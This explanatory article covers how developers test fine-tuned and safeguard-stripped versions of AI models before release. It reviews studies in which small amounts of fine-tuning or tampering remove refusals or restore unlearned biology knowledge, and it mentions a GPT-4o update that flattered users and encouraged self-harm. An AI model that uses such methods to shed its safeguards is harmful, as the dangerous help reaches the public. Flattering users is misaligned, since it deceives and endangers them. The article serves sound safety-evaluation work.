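# Testing fine-tuned and safeguard-stripped versions of an AI model before release

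## The released model and the versions that can be made from it

Before releasing a large AI model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause serious harm, most often with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. The version a criminal uses may differ from the one released, because people can change a model after release. They can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and they can train it further in a field where more skill means more danger. Before deciding whether to release the model, a developer can make the same changes in-house and test the results, along with the version customers will receive.

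These versions tend to share one name, so a score for "Claude" or for "gpt-oss", the open model OpenAI published in August 2025, means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

### Weights and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

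The weights get their values from training. In pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a procedure makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but has not been specifically trained to act as an assistant.

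In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or lets it produce answers and rewards the better ones (reinforcement learning). More generally, fine-tuning means any further training of a trained model, usually on far less data than the original training used. The developer does this, and anyone else with access to the weights can too.

Refusal training is a part of post-training in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Older versions aimed for outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer approach at OpenAI, in which the model gives cautions, safer alternatives and whatever information fits within the safety rules. This is probably better for users, but it makes testing harder because a count of refusals no longer shows how much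 help the model gave.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refusal can have two sources. Post-training can change the model's weights so that it refuses, or a separate classifier (a program that flags text on a given subject) can step in and return a stock reply. The user may not be able to tell which one produced the refusal.

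*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards more finely. Some limit what the model knows, for instance by removing documents on biological weapons from the training data. Others train the model to refuse. Both kinds are part of the model's weights. Other controls are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and rules about who gets access, which let a provider cut off a user or withdraw a model.

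The distinction matters when someone copies the weights. The copy includes whatever the model learned in training, at least until the new owner alters it, but not the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer applies on its own servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can install a filter, but nobody can force them to.

Safeguards around a model can greatly change its test results, as Anthropic's recent releases show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes two products with the same weights. Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers around it, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs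 about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have measured Opus 4.8's ability in cybersecurity, the field that mattered, instead of the ability of the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share.

It helps to distinguish the model from the system. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system. They note, however, that there is no common distinction and that regulators such as the EU AI Office need to provide one.

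### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and how well, under given conditions, while its propensity is what it tends to do when asked. Refusal training mainly changes propensity. The knowledge the model would have used to answer is still in the weights.

In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the released model scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. The researchers then trained a copy to comply and found that refusals of unsafe requests could fall to nearly zero while scores on GPQA, a demanding science test, held up. If refusal training had removed knowledge, it should not have been possible to reverse its effects so easily.

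Dombrowski and colleagues turn the distinction into a formula. They measure how often a model complies with dangerous open-ended requests, and separately how many multiple-choice questions it gets right on a test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. For the second measurement they look at which answer letter the model rates most probable, so that even a model inclined to refuse yields an answer. Then they multiply:

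effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions correctly but complies only 5% of the time. Its score is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, even though the model can answer no more questions than before. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference, 0.63 in this invented case, the safety gap, meaning the dangerous capability that safeguards were holding back.

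The product is a limited proxy, as they acknowledge. A model that complied with every request but knew nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing among the four answers. Choosing the right answer also doesn't show that a model can give instructions that work. Still, the formula separates compliance from knowledge, which a single score on the released model combines.

Some safeguards inside the weights target capability, which refusal training does not. Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, and "unlearning" methods are meant to remove or suppress that knowledge afterwards. Targeting capability does not guarantee that these measures will survive a determined attempt to reverse them.

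### Five versions to test

In a harmless example with made-up numbers, a publisher sells schools a chemistry assistant that is good at reaction arithmetic, such as calculating how much salt a given quantity of acid will yield. Teachers do not want it doing graded homework, so the publisher trains it to decline homework questions and adds a filter that recognises pages from its own workbooks. A tester then puts 100 workbook questions to five versions of the assistant.

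| Version | What happens to the 100 questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | The filter stops 70; the model declines 25 and answers 5 | 4 |
| Outside filters off | The model declines 85 and answers 15 | 12 |
| Helpful-only model | The model answers all 100 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | The model answers 98 and declines 2 | 77 |
| Also fine-tuned for more capability | The model answers all 100, after extra chemistry training and with a calculator | 92 |

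The released model scores 4. From this score, the publisher learns what a pupil who asks plainly will obtain, but very little about how much chemistry the assistant has learned. Turning the filter off raises the score to 12, and the increase shows the filter's effect. Refusals still keep the score low.

The developer trains the helpful-only model to follow instructions without refusing, and uses it only for testing. Its score of 80 is the first number in the table that measures chemistry ability. Bowen and colleagues add a check on the quality of such a version. On subjects where no refusals occur, it should do at least about as well as the released model. If it does worse, the developer has damaged it while making it, and its score on the sensitive subject will be too low as well.

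The fourth version starts from the released weights and is trained further until it stops refusing. It shows how much an outsider could recover, which here is nearly everything, less a few points lost to clumsy retraining. If the score had been 30, the publisher could not have told whether the refusal training was hard to undo or the tester was bad at undoing it.

With the last version, the tester tries to make the assistant more capable than the developer did. The 92 is a guess at how good the assistant could become if someone else trained it, and it is a lower bound, since a trainer with better exercises might get to 95. Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction between training that removes refusals and training that adds skill in a dangerous field. They call both malicious fine-tuning, whether an attacker does it or a developer simulates the attack. They also observe that someone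 with no bad intentions may raise a model's dangerous capability by training it to be better at ordinary science or computer security.

A model can fit more than one of the five rows. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no copy from before the refusal training. In that case, the developer has to build a helpful-only model separately. Wallace and colleagues built theirs by training refusals out of a near-final copy of gpt-oss, so it is both a helpful-only model and a model fine-tuned to stop refusing.

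Descriptions of a model's safeguards can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards. Elsewhere, it reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it treats the helpful-only variant separately. Mythos 5.1 belongs near the second row of the table. Some of its outside filters are relaxed, but its refusal training is still in place, so its scores are not those of a model that never refuses.

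### Who can make each version

Anyone with the skill and the hardware can make these versions of an open-weight model. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, so in practice the first two rows of the table are the same. Fine-tuning is the best-known way to change the model further, but people can also edit the weights directly, remove parts of the network, merge it with another model, or interfere with its internal signals while it runs. These methods are all usually called tampering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that risk tests for open weights should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

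Safeguards are sometimes weakened by accident. For example, a firm might fine-tune an open model for a routine office task, weaken its refusals as a side effect, and then publish the result, where people with worse intentions can find it. Dombrowski and colleagues treat this as a threat in its own right. The original developer cannot recall the weights or force anyone to adopt a corrected copy.

Closed models leave fewer routes:

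- **Customers with fine-tuning access.** Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API; Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as an example. Providers screen the training data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. The provider still runs the altered model, however, so it can keep its filters on and close the account.
- **Thieves.** Someone who steals the weights can do whatever the user of an open-weight model can do, and may start from a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A developer that keeps a helpful-only version for research has a particular reason to worry, since a thief who took that copy would have no refusals to remove.
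- **The developer.** It can make all five versions, and it can lend them out. Anthropic gives some outside testers a version with harmlessness training, some a version without it, and some both.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying, can draw forbidden answers from the released model. They are not on this list because they don't change the model's weights.

### Training compute

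Why can people who could never have trained a model afford to change it? The answer lies in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For ordinary language models a simple approximation serves:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, so 4 more.

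Say the chemistry assistant has 1 billion parameters and the publisher trains it on 20 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Heim and Koessler work out that a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. One such chip would need four or five days, and in practice longer, because chips rarely reach the rated speed. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the finished assistant on 20 million tokens. The cost is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousandth of the original, or between six and seven minutes on the same chip. (Reinforcement learning costs more than the formula suggests, since the model must first write the answers that the trainer will score.)

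Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses. A version of the chemistry assistant with 8 billion total parameters and 1 billion active per token would still take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on the same text, although it would need far more memory to run.

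People disagree about what to include in the compute total. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so the 1% figure may well be out of date for the newest models. Even in 2024, the small amount of compute was a poor guide to its effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

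## The case for testing a model as it could be modified

A developer that publishes a model's weights also hands out, in effect, every version that other people can afford to make from them. The argument for testing some of those versions first runs as follows:

1. Some people will modify the model.
2. Their changes can restore dangerous capability that the safeguards held back, or add more of it.
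3. Tests of the released version do not show how much.
4. Nobody can take back an open release.
5. So a developer needs tests of modified versions before it decides whether to release.

Bengio and colleagues accept the conclusion, although their report mostly avoids recommendations. They write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that the usual tests for closed models are not enough because bad actors can fine-tune open-weight ones. However, some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

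### Checking the premises

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It is much less clear how many of the people who strip safeguards from text models intend harm and could use a model's knowledge of biology to cause it, but even a few would be enough to justify testing modified versions.

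Whether modification restores or adds dangerous capability depends partly on the model. There is plenty of evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, but this restores dangerous capability only if the model had learned it in the first place. There is less evidence on adding capability. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised performance, and they say that researchers do not understand such latent capabilities well in open-weight models. Developers should therefore test modified versions, since they can't assume either that these will be dangerous or that they will be safe.

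The easiest premise to defend is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues found had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Such a site can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

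Although an irreversible release isn't necessarily harmful, any mistake in it is permanent, which is a reason to test more thoroughly beforehand. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can always open a closed model later, so waiting keeps both options available. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, took this approach when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. It had vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

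Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the results could change the release decision. If the developer will publish the model regardless, testing only documents the risk. Testing can also stop once a helpful-only model exceeds the developer's limit, because that result is enough to show that open release is a bad idea without training a more dangerous model.

### Why prompting finds only a lower bound

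Ordinary safety tests can miss the danger. People or programs send the model many prompts and record the worst response. Testers who find a harmful response know the model can produce it, but if they find none, they know only that their own prompts failed to produce one.

Testers cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

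In symbols, let h(m, x) be the harmfulness of what version m of a model produces in response to prompt x, and let m₀ be the released version. Then:

worst h(m₀, x) over the prompts tried ≤ worst h(m₀, x) over all prompts ≤ worst h(m, x) over all versions and all prompts

The left-hand quantity is the test result. The middle one is the worst output anyone could get by prompting the released model. The right-hand one is the worst output anyone could get by modifying the model and then prompting it, and it can't be smaller than the middle one because the versions it covers include the released model itself. A developer of an open-weight model needs to know the right-hand quantity, but a prompt test measures only the left-hand one.

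Testing a fine-tuned copy produces another number that is at or below the right-hand quantity. Only experiments can show whether it is also above the middle quantity, and so could serve as a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks will achieve.

### What tampering tests predicted

Che and colleagues ran such experiments on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of biology that could help with weapons. They saved eight snapshots from each method's training and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

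The researchers then attacked all 65 models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two of these disturbed its internal signals while it ran, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The researchers measured success on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best snapshot from each of four of the eight methods.

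| Version | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testing the Representation Rerouting model with prompts alone would have given a score of 28%, barely better than guessing, but brief further training could raise it to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks needed more than 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

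Some of the regained score may come from new knowledge that the model learned during the attack. This hardly matters for a release decision, since an outsider would end up with the same capable model.

The researchers also asked whether tampering could substitute for prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For each model, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks designed to recover the knowledge with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder check, they used private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Only the authors affiliated with the institute could see these attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

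Milder forms of tampering, such as removing weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, were less powerful but tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. This correlation was weaker for the institute's attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement.

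The evidence is narrower than the figure of 65 suggests, because all the models descend from one small model and most are successive snapshots from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues warn that the data points are not independent, so this is probably closer to eight or nine cases than to 65. A second experiment used nine versions of the same Llama model that other people had fine-tuned, mostly to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, though nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation with the ordinary prompt attacks. It is still unknown whether any of these results hold for models hundreds of times larger.

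### Why fine-tuning is not an upper bound either

On five of the 65 models, at least one of the institute's attacks beat fine-tuning. In the first row of the table, too, a prompt attack took the original model to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. So fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but the estimate can be too low.

A test that uses one kind of tampering is an uncertain guide to what other kinds can achieve. Casper and colleagues note that most research has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also damage safeguards by compressing a model or by training a new one on its answers. Even within fine-tuning, the outcome depends on the data, the length of training and several technical settings. Safeguards that survive one attack can fail against another, and nobody has enough computing power to try every combination. An attacker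 may also use a method published after the model's release.

A tampering simulation gives a higher lower bound on what others could extract from a model, so Tse and colleagues seem too generous when they write that such simulations give "tighter upper bounds". The developer still has to decide how far above the lower bound the truth might lie. Engineers face a similar problem with buildings, which they design for loads several times greater than they expect. Che and colleagues borrow this idea when they recommend testing models under more stress than ordinary use would bring. But engineers can base the multiple on a long record of collapses, and nobody has shown how large the margin should be for AI models.

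### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should report both dangerous-capability results for a version of the model without safeguards and refusal results for the version with them, because either set of results alone leaves out information a decision-maker needs.

If a company reports only refusals, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or refuses to use it. The chemistry assistant's publisher had the same problem with its score of 4.

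If the company reports only that the version without safeguards is dangerous, readers know that the weights should stay private, but not whether a monitored API would be safe. Even a reassuring result without safeguards leaves something out, because the company may be relying on weak refusals that will matter when its next model is more capable. The two results together give four cases:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
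|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | API and open release are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | API with restrictions may be safe; no open weights | No release until safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four leading models of 2024. They estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and compliance from 39 open-ended questions that a classifier had marked unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy counts as too dangerous, both models are over the threshold, but o1 might be suitable for a restricted API while GPT-4o needs better safeguards first.

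Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, and the paper suggests that, on the same 60% limit, both might be safe even with open weights. That goes further than the evidence allows, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and did not fine-tune these four models. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and people who modified the models after an open release could get higher ones. The researchers do call the case studies illustrations rather than definitive assessments.

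One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, its refusals are irrelevant, and if a closed model's safeguards are reliable, the capability behind them matters less. Bowen and colleagues answer that testing should also inform plans for later models and for when a safeguard fails. This is a good reason to test both with and without safeguards, but the objection is partly right for a single open release. The result without safeguards matters far more in that case, so a developer who can run only one of the tests should choose that one.

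### Marginal and absolute risk

Some people object that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, rather than by its danger alone. On this view, one more model changes little if criminals can already download something equally useful. The alternative is to judge absolute risk by limiting how dangerous any released model may be, whatever else is available.

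The two views can lead to opposite decisions. In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes its new open-weight model for harm, and the model scores 66 on a 100-point test of practical help with dangerous laboratory work. The best open model already available scores 64 after the same fine-tuning. The developer may release its model under a marginal rule that allows an increase of up to 3 points, but not under an absolute rule that forbids any score above 60.

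The marginal rule has a strong argument in its favour here, because withholding the new model would leave the old one, which scores 64, on thousands of hard drives, and honest users would lose a better tool for very little gain in safety. But if earlier developers had followed the same rule, the best open model could have gone from 55 to 58, then 61, then 64, passing the limit of 60 without anyone breaking the rule or having to decide whether 64 was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Marginal risk seems the better guide to a single decision, but a poor standing rule unless there is also a ceiling.

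The objection doesn't remove the need to test modified versions, because the marginal rule also used the modified models' results, 66 and 64. If anything, it makes testing more demanding, since the developer has to fine-tune the rival model too. If the developer had compared its own model with a rival that still refused, the new model would have looked like a much larger advance than it was.

Competing closed models are harder to account for in the baseline. One might score 80 without its safeguards, but a criminal can't download it, so treating 80 as already available would make almost any open release look harmless. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models, and the choice of baseline affects how reassuring such a comparison is. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

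### Skill, outer safeguards, security and cost

Most people who download a model don't know how to fine-tune it, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many lack either the skill or the incentive to remove its safeguards. But a single professional team could remove them and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run, as Tse and colleagues describe.

The size of a model is a better reason for reassurance than the skill an attacker needs. Running the largest open models takes a lot of hardware, and according to the same framework, their misuse is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This reduces the number of potential attackers, but those who remain are the ones best able to carry out an attack.

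Developers of closed models object instead that their outer safeguards stay in place. Tse and colleagues agree that these safeguards allow higher capability thresholds for closed models. Theft of the model would remove that protection, and Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. In the experiments on Llama, tampering also gave a rough warning of prompt attacks that the testers had not seen. Prompt attacks threaten closed models too, so their developers have another reason to test modified versions.

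Still, the objection is partly right. A closed developer that gets a bad result can respond with stronger filters and tighter security, and can keep improving them after release. An open-weight developer that gets the same result may have to withhold the model, so it has more reason to pay for the most thorough tests.

Making a dangerous version of a model to test it creates a risk that someone will steal it, so Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and restricted access. That may be enough for a version that merely stops refusing requests, which a thief could usually make from the ordinary weights anyway. A version with extra training in a dangerous field is more worrying, particularly if the developer decides not to release the model because of the test results, since the test copy may then be the most dangerous version in existence. Before making such a version, the developer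 should plan how to delete it.

The last objection is that testing costs fall hardest on small developers, who can't spread them over large revenues. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, at least on the models that researchers have studied. It costs more to try many attacks and properly measure what each altered model can do.

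Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A more capable model would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below would need only simplified evaluation. This would spare most small developers the heavier testing, since their models are rarely near the frontier. It works less well for a small model trained specifically in biology, which could be far behind the frontier in general ability but close to it in the one field that matters. Its developer would need at least an inexpensive test in that field to find out which level of evaluation the model should get.

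## How much fine-tuning weakens refusal training

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly measured how many dangerous requests chat models answer before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful data nearly always removes most of a model's refusals. The effect of harmless data varies much more.

### Harmful training data

Most later papers cite an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers with the worst rating.

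| Model | Before | After training on 10 harmful examples | After training on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models were not just repeating memorised answers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that the training removed a general restraint and exposed behaviour that was already there. That seems right, since ten examples could hardly have taught a model to write malware.

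Both models are now obsolete, but newer open models have done no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each, with 40 variations of each kind. It discarded any version that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test and kept the most harmful of the rest. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as whether the model complies.

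All 21 models could reach a score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Among the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A few trials on larger models suggest that size gives no protection. After the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

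There is less evidence on the largest open models. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that about $500 of fine-tuning cut Kimi K2.5's refusals on a standard test from 100% to 5%. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the pattern in smaller models.

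Many people who want a model without refusals can use one that someone else has already edited instead of training their own. A pilot study in *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found almost no guardrails left in open models edited this way.

### Harmless training data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2's share rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19% with three collections, one of which included images. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so a developer worried about one subject should not rely on the average across subjects.

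Studies of newer models have found similar results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than with harmful data. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

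Dombrowski and colleagues found that, in one case, safe and harmful training data weakened refusals almost equally. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered practically none of their dangerous biology requests before fine-tuning. It answered 74% after training on a few dozen safe responses, many of which were refusals, and 73% after training on harmful ones. Their tests and training settings differed from those of Hossain and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer can't assume that harmless data will weaken refusals only slightly.

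Nobody has fully explained why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that refusals depend on a mechanism on the output side of the model, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it. If so, refusals should be easy to lose but also fairly easy to restore.

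In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tried to separate the effect of new material from the effect of training itself. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless collections of 14,624 questions and answers each. In a control experiment, they had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions, then trained it on those. Its harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers, and in one case it fell at first. They conclude that unfamiliar content causes most of the increase in harmfulness, since the training procedure was the same with both sets of answers.

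The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to the download pages of the base versions, which have had no refusal training. If the researchers used those versions, some of the rise in harmfulness may instead have come from the models learning to follow instructions. Training a base model on its own answers would teach it much less about following instructions than training it on the original answers, which could also explain the control result. The other studies used chat models, so the general finding about harmless data doesn't depend on this paper.

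Accidental damage to refusal training could be common, because many people fine-tune open models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of just four small models. Most of their developers presumably wanted a better tool for some task and gave little thought to refusals.

### How much the scores vary

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether repeating a fine-tuning job would produce the same safety score. They ran each job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after every pass. With the control experiment, this gave 150 fine-tuned versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe instructions and counted how many it answered.

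Fine-tuning on either of the original collections made both models substantially more harmful. But after four passes through one of the collections, the Llama model answered between 73% and 82% of the instructions depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 instructions between runs with the same data and settings. A researcher who ran the job once before adding a safeguard and once after could easily mistake a difference of this size for the safeguard's effect.

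Some of the variation appears even without retraining, because chat models usually generate text partly at random. One fine-tuned model's response to a hateful request was a rebuke on one attempt and xenophobic abuse on another. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend repeated runs, despite the extra resources they require. For a developer deciding on a release, the worst result from several runs is probably more useful than the average, since an attacker can also try several times and keep the best result.

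The number of requests a model answers is also a poor measure of how harmful its answers are. On requests for hate speech, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic after fine-tuning. The toxicity of the Llama model's answers changed much less, although it complied with more requests overall. One answer that counted as compliance was a harmless remark about the economy.

A chance spread of nine points cannot explain a rise from 1.8% to 88.8%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences that papers report between models, datasets or defences.

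### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Fewer studies cover closed models, and their results conflict. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that malicious fine-tuning also removed the guardrails from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, despite their providers' moderation systems.

When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data, the model instead became less harmful. OpenAI had probably added its own protections. The fine-tuning log showed a safety evaluation, and OpenAI flagged the researchers' account partway through the experiment, almost certainly because of the test questions.

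A provider can also mix examples of refusals into a customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of worst-rated answers after training on 100 harmful examples fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Screening the customer's data is less dependable, since a dataset can weaken refusals without containing anything harmful. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), an attack of this kind cut the safety scores of open models by more than 60% on average.

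Stanford HAI's brief says that removing guardrails is just as easy and affordable for closed models as for open ones. This was a fair reading of the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, but it is too strong as a general rule because the provider of a closed model still controls the altered version. Most of these measurements are on models from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain how well the protections on the newest fine-tunable closed models would withstand fine-tuning.

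### The safety gap by model size

A count of refusals does not measure how good a model's help would be. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built their toolkit to measure the safety gap, which is the rise in accuracy × compliance once someone has stripped the safeguards. This measure covers both the model's knowledge and its willingness to help.

The earlier invented example, a model with 70% accuracy and 5% compliance, assumed that removing the refusals cost no knowledge. Suppose it costs a little:

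before: 70% × 5% = 3.5%

after: 68% × 95% = 64.6%

The safety gap is 61.1 percentage points.

The next table shows the same calculation for the toolkit's biology results before and after harmful fine-tuning. Some gaps differ by a point from the difference between the columns beside them because of rounding.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Dangerous requests answered, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Gap in points |
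|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% | 32 |
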